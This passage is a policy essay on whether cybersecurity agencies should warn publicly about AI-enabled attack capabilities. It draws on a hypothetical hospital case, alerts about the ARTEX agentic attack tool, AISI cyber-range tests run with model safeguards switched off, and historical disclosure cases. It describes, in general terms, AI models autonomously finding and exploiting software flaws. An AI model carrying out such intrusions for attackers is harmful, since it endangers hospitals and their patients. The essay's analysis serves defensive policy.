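# Should cybersecurity agencies publicly disclose AI-enabled attack capability?

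## What an agency discloses when it warns about AI-enabled attacks

Government cybersecurity agencies publish warnings so that companies, hospitals and public bodies can protect their computer systems against threats they might not notice alone. During 2026, agencies in the United States, Canada, Britain, Germany, Italy and Switzerland all warned about attackers who use artificial intelligence (AI). Attackers can read the same warnings, and some may learn from them what is worth trying, so an agency has to decide how much of what it knows to make public. Agencies have faced a similar problem for decades with secret software flaws, but what they now learn about AI is often not a flaw.

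Suppose an agency learns that a new AI model can find and exploit flaws in a patient-records system that several hundred hospitals use. As far as the agency knows, nobody has attacked a hospital this way, and the system's maker has no fix. If the agency publishes what it knows, the hospitals can take precautions instead of running the system as before, but criminals also learn where to point a model. This case is hypothetical, but more than 100 people signed an open letter that named hospitals among the organisations soon at risk from AI-enabled attacks, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). An FBI alert of November 2026, which JC Post reprinted as *FBI warning* (2026), lists healthcare among the sectors that attackers had already targeted with an AI hacking tool.

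### A capability is not a flaw

An AI-enabled attack capability is something an AI system lets attackers do, or do faster, more cheaply or on a larger scale. In the hospital case, it is the model's ability to search software for flaws and exploit them. Four related terms are easy to confuse with this one.

- **Vulnerability:** a specific weakness in a system or process, such as a login page in the records system that fails to check passwords properly.
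- **Exploit:** the code or method that makes use of a vulnerability, such as a script that gets past that login page. The glossary in the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, adds that a "zero-day" exploit uses a vulnerability for which no security fix exists.
- **Attack technique:** a general method that attackers use against many victims, such as sending staff a fake email to obtain their passwords.
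- **Incident:** something that has happened to a particular victim. The FBI's November alert gives an example: attackers stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

The difference matters because a maker can fix a vulnerability, and publicity about it does little harm once users have installed the fix. But even if the records company fixes every flaw the model has found, the capability remains, and the model can look for more flaws in the same software or in the software that runs the hospital's scanners. A capability can also grow without any new vulnerability, when a model exploits old weaknesses faster than people could. Capabilities also tend to spread. A 2026 guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, described AI flaw-finding as a "capability class" that other developers were likely to reproduce, and pointed to similar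 systems from OpenAI and the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group.

### Who would have to decide

In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend civilian federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure. It has no foreign spying mission. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The FBI investigates computer crime and publishes warnings drawn from its cases. As the domestic security service, it also gathers intelligence.

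The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is Britain's main public adviser on the subject and also helps victims of serious incidents. It is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and calls itself "GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre" in *Risk facing UK "widely underestimated", cyber chief to warn*. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests advanced models and does not collect intelligence.

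The NSA and GCHQ both combine network defence with intelligence collection on a large scale, the FBI does so to a lesser degree, and CISA and AISI work only on defence. Lohn (2025) notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that national governments warn others about adversaries' capabilities and also have the authority to penetrate rival networks. A flaw that endangers a hospital might also give access to a foreign ministry's network, so an agency that does both jobs has a reason to keep quiet about it.

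### How an agency finds out

An agency can run its own tests, as AISI does on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to break into. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by AISI on 1 December 2026, reports that the two OpenAI models took over AISI's most difficult range in every completed run, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI had built its harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC and had planted no way into this one, so the models had to find their own.

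An agency can learn of a danger through testing before anyone is hurt, but the test conditions are artificial. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. An agency with a similar result for hospital software would know that the attack worked in the laboratory, but would still have to guess how far the result applied to a working hospital.

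Incidents supply firmer evidence, but they supply it later. Victims report break-ins, and investigators examine them and find a pattern. Much of what agencies said in late 2026 came from incidents, and much of it concerned ARTEX, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out several stages of a break-in by itself. The FBI says criminals were using ARTEX by August 2026, and it issued its alert on 13 November. An agency that waits for incidents can be sure that the threat exists, but by then some attackers will have known about the capability for months.

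AI companies are often the first to know what attacks a model can carry out, since they can test it before anyone outside has used it. In *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, New Zealand's NCSC reports Anthropic's claim that its model Claude Mythos Preview can find unknown flaws and turn them into working exploits. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to prepare technology developers and cybersecurity agencies for such models. In Britain, AISI's evaluations of the latest models followed work with developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). An agency that learns of a capability from a company depends on that company's candour and tests, at least until it can run its own. It also can't control whether the capability stays secret, because the company can publish whenever it likes.

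Some agencies also have an intelligence arm to draw on. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) combines classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources, so readers cannot always tell which sources a judgement is based on.

### What AI adds to real attacks

By late 2026 the agencies largely agreed that AI was making attacks faster, cheaper and more numerous, but was not yet giving attackers new kinds of weakness to exploit. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) says that tools like ARTEX let attackers reach more organisations by more routes, but do not change their techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, all of them on familiar weaknesses.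 Otto's *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (2026) describes similar Swiss, Italian and German alerts. The FBI says that some intruders with ARTEX went from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours. The agencies seem to agree less about skill: the FBI says that people with minimal expertise can now run complex operations, while the NCSC says the tools offer nothing that a typical attacker could not already obtain. Both could be true if the NCSC's typical attacker is already fairly competent. For now the tools are also noisy, which helps defenders to spot them, though the NCSC warns that later ones may be stealthier. These warnings describe attacks in autumn 2026, and AISI's tests suggest that the strongest models could do much more with their safeguards off.

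### Five levels of detail

A warning can stop at any of several depths. The table applies them to the hospital case.

| Level | What the agency would reveal | What a hospital could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| That a threat exists | AI models have become much better at breaking into networks | Move security work up the budget |
| Its class | Models can find and exploit unknown flaws in software without human help | Take systems off the open internet where it can |
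| What it affects | The name and versions of the records system | Isolate that system, or switch to paper for a while |
| How it works | Where the flaws lie and how the model uses them | Block the route and watch for attempts |
| The working tool | The exploit itself, or the software that steers the model | Test its own defences, as an attacker could too |

Real notices rarely fit in one row. A headline alone can disclose that a threat exists, as with the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). CISA's alert stays mostly at the class level. It names several tools, explains that they increase speed and scale, and recommends general measures such as prompt updates and stronger logins. Four days after CISA sent that alert to its subscribers, the FBI disclosed more detail in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government*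 (2026), which includes a long list of indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as network addresses, that defenders can look for in their own records. ("Super Intelligence" is the US administration's official name for all AI.)

Indicators don't fit neatly into the table. They come from knowledge of how attackers work, but they mainly help a reader recognise an attack. Someone who wanted to carry one out would learn little from them beyond a hint about which traces to hide. An agency can therefore sometimes give defenders quite precise help without disclosing the attack method.

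The bottom row deserves separate treatment because an agency cannot recall a working tool, although it can update a vague warning. The developer of ARTEX removed the program from the code-sharing site GitHub in October 2026, after its misuse had become public, but copies and modified versions stayed in circulation. In early November, researchers could still see more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

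Agencies also withhold facts that have little to do with capability. A CISA spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies attackers had breached (Greig, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, 2026). The FBI did not name the government bodies involved or the people responsible (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026). These omissions may protect victims and investigations, and a hospital would lose almost nothing by them.

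### Four audiences

The agency must also choose whom to tell, and the smallest audiences can usually be trusted with the most.

**The affected maker** is the only party that can repair the records system, and its engineers need to know exactly how the flaws work. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a long-standing practice, means telling the maker privately first and the public once a fix exists or a deadline passes. With AI, it is often worth telling the model's developer too, since it may be able to strengthen its safeguards or close the accounts of people who misuse the model. Neither step is possible if the model has open weights, meaning that anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. If the capability threatens software in general, no single maker can fix the problem.

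Officials cleared to see classified material can protect government networks, find money and talk to allies. They cannot repair the software, and they are not allowed to share what they know with the hospitals that run it.

**A sector**, here the security staff of several hundred hospitals, can isolate the system and prepare for an outage. An agency should probably assume that anything it tells so many people will leak within weeks.

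The public includes patients, who can do very little about a hospital's software. It also includes small clinics that are not on any mailing list, independent researchers who might find a remedy, politicians who might fund one, and the attackers.

### The date, and the choice as a whole

The timing of a warning can matter as much as its content. Developers control access to the newest closed models and add safeguards, so attackers may not be able to use them freely, but open-weight models later reach similar ability. AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If the model in the hospital case came out in December 2026 and the shorter gap held, attackers could expect an open model of similar ability between April and July 2027. The records company would have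 roughly until then to write a fix and get hospitals to install it. It would have much less time once the agency publicly named the flaw. The NCSC wrote in May 2025 that attackers were exploiting disclosed vulnerabilities within days, and it expected AI to shorten the interval further.

For each of the twenty combinations of five levels and four audiences, the agency can choose a disclosure date or decide never to disclose. Under one plausible plan, it would give the maker and the model's developer the full method on the first day, and tell cleared officials the name of the product. It would tell hospitals the name once the maker had a temporary workaround, and the public when the fix came out. It would share the exploit with no one but the maker. A bolder agency might also tell the public on the first day that models can now find flaws of this class, without saying where. American and British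 agencies did something similar in their cryptography notices of December 2026, announcing a threat but withholding the method.

The two plans differ only on whether the agency should give everyone a general warning before there is a fix. Both disclose some information and withhold some, so asking whether the agency should "disclose" does not distinguish them. Supporters of the cautious plan have to believe that even such a vague warning would help attackers more than it would help the hospitals.

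## The argument that a warning advertises the risk

The case for the cautious plan starts from the fact that true information can do harm. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. An agency may still be right to issue a warning that is hazardous in this sense. Bostrom thinks that in many cases it is best to ignore the hazard, because the benefits of information are so large and ignorance is often more dangerous.

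### Which hazard goes with which level of detail

Bostrom names about thirty kinds of information hazard, and four matter for agency warnings. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details, and sometimes proof that something is possible is enough to create one. An attention hazard comes from pointing people to information they could already find. A signalling hazard arises when a statement reveals something about whoever makes it. Bostrom's examples mostly concern reputations, such as serious academics avoiding a subject that attracts cranks. The concept also fits an agency whose warning reveals what it can detect and what worries it.

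The first three kinds match the levels of detail in the hospital case roughly as follows.

| Level | Main hazard | What an attacker might gain |
|---|---|---|
| That a threat exists | Attention | A reason to try AI tools |
| Its class | Idea, or attention if the fact is already public | The knowledge that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws without help |
| What it affects | Mostly attention | One product to search instead of thousands |
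| How it works | Data | The location of the flaws |
| The working tool | Data | An attack that is ready to run |

Signalling has no row because it depends on who publishes and can occur at any level.

AI makes the distinction between ideas and data less clear. Bostrom writes that a general idea may be all a well-prepared developer needs, since such a person can work out the details. A capable model could do much of that work for someone unprepared. An attacker who learned only the name of the records system could have a model look for the flaws, so naming the product might be almost as dangerous as describing the method. But a model that can search one product with little effort can also search fifty, and might find the flaws in the records system without any hint. It isn't obvious whether AI makes naming the product more or less dangerous overall.

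People often confuse these hazards with public panic, which can cause harm without any attacker, for example if patients read the warning and cancel their operations. The cryptography notices of December 2026 caused milder confusion. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to adopt new algorithms quickly. An agency can often reduce panic by explaining more, but the usual remedy for an information hazard that helps attackers is to withhold detail.

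A warning might also be embarrassing, for example if it revealed that the agency had known about the danger for months or that intruders had got into a ministry. Bostrom lists embarrassment as a separate hazard, but it doesn't help attackers. Officials have a motive to present it as a security risk. Bostrom notes that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on how access to secrets brings status inside secretive institutions. When an official says that a warning would be an information hazard, it is reasonable to ask which attackers would gain from it and how.

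### The argument in four premises

In its full form, the argument against warning the public runs:

1. The warning tells some attackers something they did not know or were not attending to.
2. Some of them can act on it.
3. They can act before defenders do.
4. The agency could have protected defenders more quietly.

Therefore the agency should not warn publicly.

If premises 1 to 3 are true, the warning would cause some attacks, but it could still be justified if it prevented many more. Premise 4 is therefore needed to show that the warning is a mistake. If hospitals could have had the same protection in private, the public warning caused extra attacks without preventing any more. This reasoning requires the private protection to be about as good. If it reaches only half the hospitals, the agency still has to compare the attacks a public warning would cause with those it would prevent, and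 formal models can help with that.

Bostrom gives a good reason to think attackers learn from public warnings. There are countless ways to do harm, and an adversary has to search for the ones most likely to work. Defenders shorten that search when they discuss their worst weaknesses in public. Criminals also have limited staff and tend to keep using methods that already pay. A gang that had never considered AI tools might try them after reading a notice about hospital software.

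However, agencies are rarely the first to reveal a threat. Criminals were using ARTEX months before the FBI's alert, and AISI and the AI companies publish test results. An official notice can still draw attention to a subject that is already public, though less than it would to a new one, and Bostrom warns against assuming that further discussion of a public idea is harmless. To settle whether warnings encourage criminals, researchers would need to compare criminals' discussions and attempted attacks before and after a warning, and make the same comparison for a similar threat that no agency had warned about. Without the second comparison, they couldn't tell whether the warning caused a rise or the rise continued the trend that had prompted the warning.

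**Can they use it?** The first two premises are in tension. People skilled enough to act on a warning usually follow the field and already know its contents, so a warning can cause attacks only if some attackers are competent but uninformed. There were probably few of them in the past, but AI may increase the number, because a model can supply skill that its user lacks. The FBI's view of how little expertise attackers now need supports the premise that they can use a warning, and the NCSC's more sceptical view counts against it.

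The effect of a warning also depends on whether attackers have access to the model. Some attackers who read in December about a closed model's abilities would have to wait months for an open-weight equivalent, although they could plan in the meantime. Researchers could measure the effect directly by giving people of modest skill the same model and a simulated hospital network, showing the warning to half of them, and seeing whether that half got further.

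The argument that a warning advertises the risk assumes that attackers can act on the warning before defenders do. That is often true when the warning describes a specific flaw. Attackers need only days to exploit it, as the NCSC has noted, and a hospital cannot replace its records system that fast. The assumption is much weaker for a general warning. An attacker who learns only that models can find unknown flaws still has to find one, while a hospital can start taking systems off the open internet the same day.

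The premise also depends on attackers starting only when the agency publishes. If some started months earlier, silence only gives them more time to attack unprepared hospitals. Checking this requires the dates when attackers first tried the method and when each hospital finished its precautions. An average completion date would mislead, since a gang can do well by attacking only the slowest hospitals.

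An agency has several quieter options than a public warning. Besides alerting the model's developer, it can phone the most exposed hospitals and ask the records company to repair the flaws in a routine update without announcing what the update repairs. Governments also seem willing to work on AI risks in private. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports a private NSA effort and likens it to a secret regulatory regime. Biologists face a similar choice over dangerous research findings. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recommends estimating how much a finding would help good and bad actors, then disclosing it in whatever way most disadvantages the bad ones. That advice favours keeping quiet when a private message reaches everyone who needs it.

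Private disclosure suits a flaw better than an attack capability, since no single company can fix a capability and no agency can phone every clinic and small supplier. If a private notice leaks, criminals also learn that the agency wanted to hide its contents, which, as Bostrom points out, can make the information look more valuable. When an agency also collects intelligence, secrecy leaves outsiders unable to tell whether it is protecting hospitals or its own access to foreign networks. An agency could check how well its private alerts work by recording what share of exposed organisations they reached, how many acted, and how long each alert stayed private.

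### The al-Qaeda memo

The best-known evidence that warnings can inspire attackers comes from terrorism. In late 2001 Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter covering the war in Afghanistan, bought two computers to replace a smashed laptop (ArtsJournal, 2004). The seller said they came from the office of Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files* reports that, according to the *Journal*, American officials had confirmed the computers' files as authentic.

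One file was a message to Atif dated 15 April 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy. Cullison published it in *The Atlantic* in 2004, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, by René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, quotes it at length. Al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them". His enemies, he explained, kept worrying aloud that such weapons were simple to make from easily obtained materials.

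This is almost a textbook attention hazard. The underlying science was already in print, and al-Zawahiri's message listed books and journal articles for Atif to obtain. The warnings gave him a direction and assured him that the work would be easy. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that al-Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defense secretary. On television in November 1997, Cohen held up a bag of sugar and greatly exaggerated the danger, saying that the same quantity of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population.

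The memo is limited evidence, partly because it is one man's account of his own motives, in a message urging a colleague to help. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Al-Qaeda had a committee for weapons of mass destruction from the early 1990s, and bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty in 1998. Harvard's Belfer Center describes the anthrax project as running in parallel with a search for a nuclear bomb, probably as another route to the same scale of killing. So the American warnings may have influenced which weapon al-Qaeda pursued more than whether it pursued one.

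The project does not support the second premise. It began in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The first scientist al-Qaeda recruited could not obtain a disease-causing strain, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor had to abandon the laboratory in Kandahar when the American-led invasion began in October 2001. The Belfer Center calls the project sophisticated, but Pita and Gunaratna's account suggests it never came close to a usable weapon.

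That failure is only partly reassuring about AI. Al-Zawahiri wrote that finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way forward, but al-Qaeda never found one who could do the job. For an attack on computers, a capable model might provide that expertise. Al-Zawahiri also picked up on the claim that the weapons were easy to make, which suggests that agencies should avoid saying how easy an attack is. They can usually tell defenders that a threat is serious without doing so.

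### The Smyth Report

Unlike al-Qaeda, which had the motive but not the means, the Soviet Union in 1945 had both, and the United States gave it an official guide. On 11 August, two days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US War Department gave the press *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, an account of the atomic bomb project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Smyth wrote for engineers and scientists who could explain the subject to their fellow citizens, and he said that secrecy had affected the report's content and emphasis. The project's leaders wanted partly to justify the public money they had spent, but Smyth later recalled that they thought it far more important to make clear how much the bomb had changed world politics. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, also used the report to limit what anyone involved could say.

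Smyth and his reviewers worked from written criteria. An item had to help readers understand the project or be of real scientific interest. It also had to pass at least one of these tests:

- competent scientists already knew it, or could deduce it from what they knew and from the project's success;
- it had no real bearing on making bombs;
- a team of fifteen, with no more than five senior members, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

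Most of these tests concern rediscovery, in which a second party independently finds out what someone else is keeping secret. They are the right tests for the first premise because they examine what a rival would soon know anyway.

Even so, the report helped Soviet scientists, who consulted it when they ran into certain obstacles. A Soviet publisher printed about 30,000 copies of a Russian translation. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a pioneer of the French nuclear programme, called the report's details invaluable, because nothing helps a large research effort more than knowing in advance which approaches can succeed. A competent scientist might have guessed each fact in the report, but would also have made many wrong guesses, and the report showed which ones were right. The criteria did not account for this, and an agency that checks a warning sentence by sentence could overlook it too.

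Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* calls the book "brilliantly misleading" because it focused on the physics and left out most of the chemistry, engineering and metallurgy, which were harder. Goldschmidt could still be right, since a reader could learn which route to take without learning how to build the factories.

It is unclear how much time the report saved the Soviet Union. The bombing of Hiroshima had already revealed the most important fact, that a bomb was possible, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs had been passing secrets from inside the project to Moscow. In 1947 Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, called publication a serious breach of security. But Goldschmidt, who saw exactly how the report helped rivals, thought publishing it was right on balance, because complete silence would have increased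 public demand for information and led to worse leaks. His argument is an objection to premise 4, since withholding the report might not have kept the information secret. The case offers little evidence about premise 3, because citizens had no equivalent of a software fix to install. They needed the information to judge their government's policy.

The August text mentioned an unexpected problem that had nearly stopped the reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, from working. That sentence was removed from the edition that Princeton University Press published in September. The Russian translators had both versions and noticed the deletion, which showed them that the sentence mattered, and they kept it in their translation. An agency that cuts details from a published warning also risks drawing attention to them, since anyone can save a copy of the original.

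### The blogger and the agency

Suppose an anonymous blogger posts online, "AI models can now find and exploit unknown flaws in hospital records software without human help." Now suppose an intelligence agency posts the same sentence instead. Any difference in what readers do must come from the source.

Attackers have much more reason to believe a claim when a cybersecurity agency makes it. The warning also implies that this threat matters more than others, since the agency sees many and chose to mention this one. More people will read it, too. In a similar case on 2 December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). A blogger could have written the same thing as a guess, but because it came from those three bodies,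 readers could tell that the discoveries were real and that officials took them seriously. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their own unreleased models had found the weaknesses, according to Raw Story's *'Take this seriously'* (2026).

Defenders also benefit from having an agency's name on a warning, often more than attackers do. A hospital's head of security can hardly shut down the records system on the word of an anonymous blogger, but can take an official notice to the board for approval. Attackers have less need for an official source because they can try a technique without anyone's permission.

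An agency's authority can help defenders without helping attackers, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that isolating the records system costs a hospital $1 million, that a successful attack would cost it $10 million, and that attackers will reach every hospital if the blogger's claim is true. The hospital should isolate the system if it thinks the claim has more than a 10% chance of being true. A gang that must spend $5,000 on an attempt, for a ransom of $500,000, should try at anything above 1%. If the blogger's post persuades both that the chance is 5%, the gang attacks and the hospital does nothing. If the agency raises the figure to 90%, the hospital isolates its system, and the gang attacks as it would have anyway.

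The result depends on attempts taking little time and money. In 1945 a wrong choice of method could waste years of a government's work and whole factories, so official confirmation of what had succeeded was very valuable to a rival. A criminal gang may also have a hundred leads and only enough staff to follow ten, in which case it would follow the agency's hint first. But attempts are getting cheaper, and an attacker who can test a rumour for about $50, the computing cost of AISI's fastest run, has little need for an agency to confirm it.

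Hospitals have no such easy test, so they depend on the agency being right. If it were wrong, several hundred of them would have spent $1 million each because of its notice, and they would probably treat the next one more like the blogger's.

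## When disclosure helps defenders more than attackers

A warning that helps some attackers can still be worth issuing if it helps defenders more. Scholars of law, political science and AI governance have reached different conclusions about when that happens, largely because they have different attackers and remedies in mind.

### Software and minefields

Computer security experts often say there is no security through obscurity, while a slogan of the Second World War was "loose lips sink ships". In 2004 the legal scholar Peter Swire asked how both could be right. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises his answer, which sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders.

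| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: both sides already know | Open source: outsiders find and fix flaws |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: the enemy learns where the mines are | Information sharing: both sides learn something they need |

Disclosure often helps software defenders more than attackers because attackers can keep trying until they find the weaknesses themselves. An army may get only one chance to cross a minefield, so a map would help it a great deal, whereas a hacker can easily probe a firewall thousands of times. Swire told critics in *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (2004) that computer security often involves many attacks, by attackers who learn from each one and talk to each other. Secrets about the defences don't last long under those conditions, though Swire would still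 keep passwords secret.

By this reasoning, an agency gains little from staying quiet about what a widely available AI model can do, since anyone with access can test it repeatedly. The case for silence is stronger when the model is unreleased and outsiders can't test it.

Swire also argued that the value of disclosure depends on how defenders are organised. An army gains less from it because it can tell only its own soldiers where the mines are and order them to take precautions. Disclosure does more good when there are many independent users, no way to warn them without also informing attackers, and nobody with the authority to make them act. Hospitals fit that description fairly well, which counts against the premise that an agency could protect them just as well in private.

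Critics thought the secrets themselves needed more attention. Shostack (2004) argued in *Swire on Disclosure* that it is hard to estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt, and that a defender who guesses too low will make bad decisions. Swire agreed that the estimate is often hard. *Security by Obscurity*, from Princeton's technology policy centre CITP, points out that cryptographers keep secrets too, but choose them carefully. They rely on secret keys, which they can replace after a leak, and they can calculate how hard those keys are to guess. An AI capability is a poor secret by that standard, because nobody can replace it once it is known or calculate how long attackers will take to notice it.

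### What attackers already know

After the September 2001 attacks, American agencies withheld much more information that terrorists might use. Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, ask when withholding it makes the public safer. They distinguish target-specific information, which reveals a weakness the government already knows about, from general information, which people can analyse to discover new weaknesses.

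In one model, the government looks for weaknesses to fix while terrorists look for weaknesses to attack, and publishing general information speeds up both searches. Terrorists who keep searching may find a better target, but they also give the government more time to fix it. If the government searches much faster, terrorists do best to strike early, usually at something less valuable. Publication can therefore reduce the expected damage even though it helps terrorists find targets.

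Disclosure can help defenders by letting outsiders find weaknesses and propose fixes, as happened with a fingerprint system at the US border. Two outside researchers used published data on fingerprint readers to show that terrorists could evade the system. They also proposed a change that would improve its performance even against people who knew exactly how it worked. The officials running the system had not considered the problem, so they would not have known to ask for help.

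Publishing a known weakness makes terrorists more likely to learn of the target but usually makes an attack on it less likely to succeed. Suppose the swabs used to detect explosives at airports missed one type. Terrorists would need a lot of research to find that out, so officials should keep quiet. But anyone can see trains carrying dangerous chemicals within a few blocks of the US Capitol. Publishing that risk gives terrorists very little information and may push somebody to reduce it.

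Public pressure matters because private owners suffer only part of the harm from an attack. Many American electricity substations rely on custom transformers that take months to replace, and the industry became serious about stockpiling spares only after many articles drew attention to the danger. A medical records company may likewise underinvest in security if a break-in would mostly harm patients and hospitals.

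Shapiro and Siegel are more optimistic about private disclosure when the information concerns a specific target, because the government then knows whom to tell. With general information, officials would have to identify every expert who might help and work out what each one needs. Information about an AI capability raises the same difficulty, because an agency can't easily list everyone who might find a defence against it.

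Their support for openness depends heavily on defenders having what they call a cognitive advantage. They were considering small terrorist groups with little capacity for research, whereas a criminal in 2026 can get research help from an AI model. Defenders can use the same models, so they may keep their lead, but an agency can no longer assume it is large.

The theory also describes a government that wants what is best for the public. Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 people who worked in homeland security. Nearly all said that resources for protection had grown since 2000, and 79% said that terrorists knew more about possible targets. Both changes should favour openness, yet 67% reported more secrecy and about 3% reported less. A possible reason is that 53% thought a political backlash was "very likely" if attackers hit a weakness that officials had disclosed. An official may take the blame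 for an attack that follows a warning, while few people will hear about the attacks it prevented. The respondents were alumni of a single training centre, and 38% of those invited replied, so the exact percentages may not hold for officials in general.

### Why AI may be different

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2, a text-generating model, for fear of misuse. It called its gradual release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Critics also drew on software security, arguing that attackers could build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that both sides' comparison to software security might not hold.

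Some researchers argue that disclosure often works for software because the maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves. Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in master-key locks, which many large buildings use. There was no simple and complete remedy short of replacing the locks, and locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, since the design of a centrifuge helps a country make a bomb but does not help its neighbours build better bunkers.

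AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are harder to change than code. Criminals have used generated speech to imitate a chief executive by phone, and no software update can stop employees from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase harm from misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

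That conclusion fits voice fraud better than the hospital case, where the attack still exploits software that somebody can repair, although some hospital equipment may be hard to update. Shevlane and Dafoe were also writing about research papers, which can include code and trained models, whereas a warning may be only a few sentences long.

Software may also be losing some of its advantages. According to Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, telling the maker first works under three conditions:

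- attackers do not already know the flaw;
- the maker can patch it before attackers rediscover it;
- users can install the patch before attackers work out from it how to exploit the flaw.

AI agents put pressure on all three. The time attackers need to turn a patch into an exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours, so even if an agency stays silent until a fix is ready, hospitals may have to rush to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. AI also speeds up repair. Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the model's public release. In the game that Landolt and colleagues analyse, defenders benefit from getting a new model before attackers do, but can be worse off when both get it at the same time.

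According to Shevlane and Dafoe, disclosure most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the information but not to discover it themselves. The argument against warnings depends on this group. AI may enlarge the group, but it could also shrink it by letting more people make the discovery unaided.

Shevlane and Dafoe also think researchers should ask what rule they would want their whole field to follow, rather than excuse publication on the grounds that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. That is sensible advice for a community that can set its own norms. A cybersecurity agency has much less control over what AI companies announce, so it seems reasonable for the agency to take into account what attackers will soon read elsewhere.

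Lohn argues that the aim is to shift the balance towards defence, whichever side has the advantage. An agency that believes AI favours attackers overall can therefore still issue a warning that helps hospitals more than it helps attackers.

### Where the accounts part ways

In the hospital case, the accounts differ most over whether to name the records system before there is a fix. Swire's reasoning leans towards naming it, since hospitals have no common commander and no secure channel that reaches them all. For Shapiro and Siegel, the choice would depend on whether attackers already suspected the product was vulnerable. If they did not, it would be better to tell the hospitals privately. Shevlane and Dafoe's approach favours waiting, unless hospitals could protect themselves without a patch.

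A general warning that models can find unknown flaws is less contentious. It gives attackers little to work with, and defenders might use it to find weaknesses that nobody in government had considered. Shevlane and Dafoe caution that such a warning achieves nothing if defenders already know about the problem.

Much of the disagreement is about how soon attackers would learn of the capability anyway, and how much faster defenders would act if an agency told them about it.

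### A simple model

A small model with invented numbers can illustrate how those two speeds interact. None of the works above contains it.

Suppose a weakness affects many systems, and defenders repair them at a rate *d*, so that a share e^(-dt) is still exposed after *t* weeks. With *d* = 0.02, defenders repair about 2% of the remaining exposed systems each week. A share *a* of attackers can use the weakness at the start, and the rest learn how at a rate *r*, so the share who can use it after *t* weeks is 1 − (1 − a)e^(-rt). Let *L* be the weekly loss if every system were exposed and every attacker could use the weakness.

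The loss in any week is *L* times the share of systems exposed times the share of attackers able. Adding up all the weeks gives:

Expected harm = L × [1/d − (1 − a)/(d + r)]

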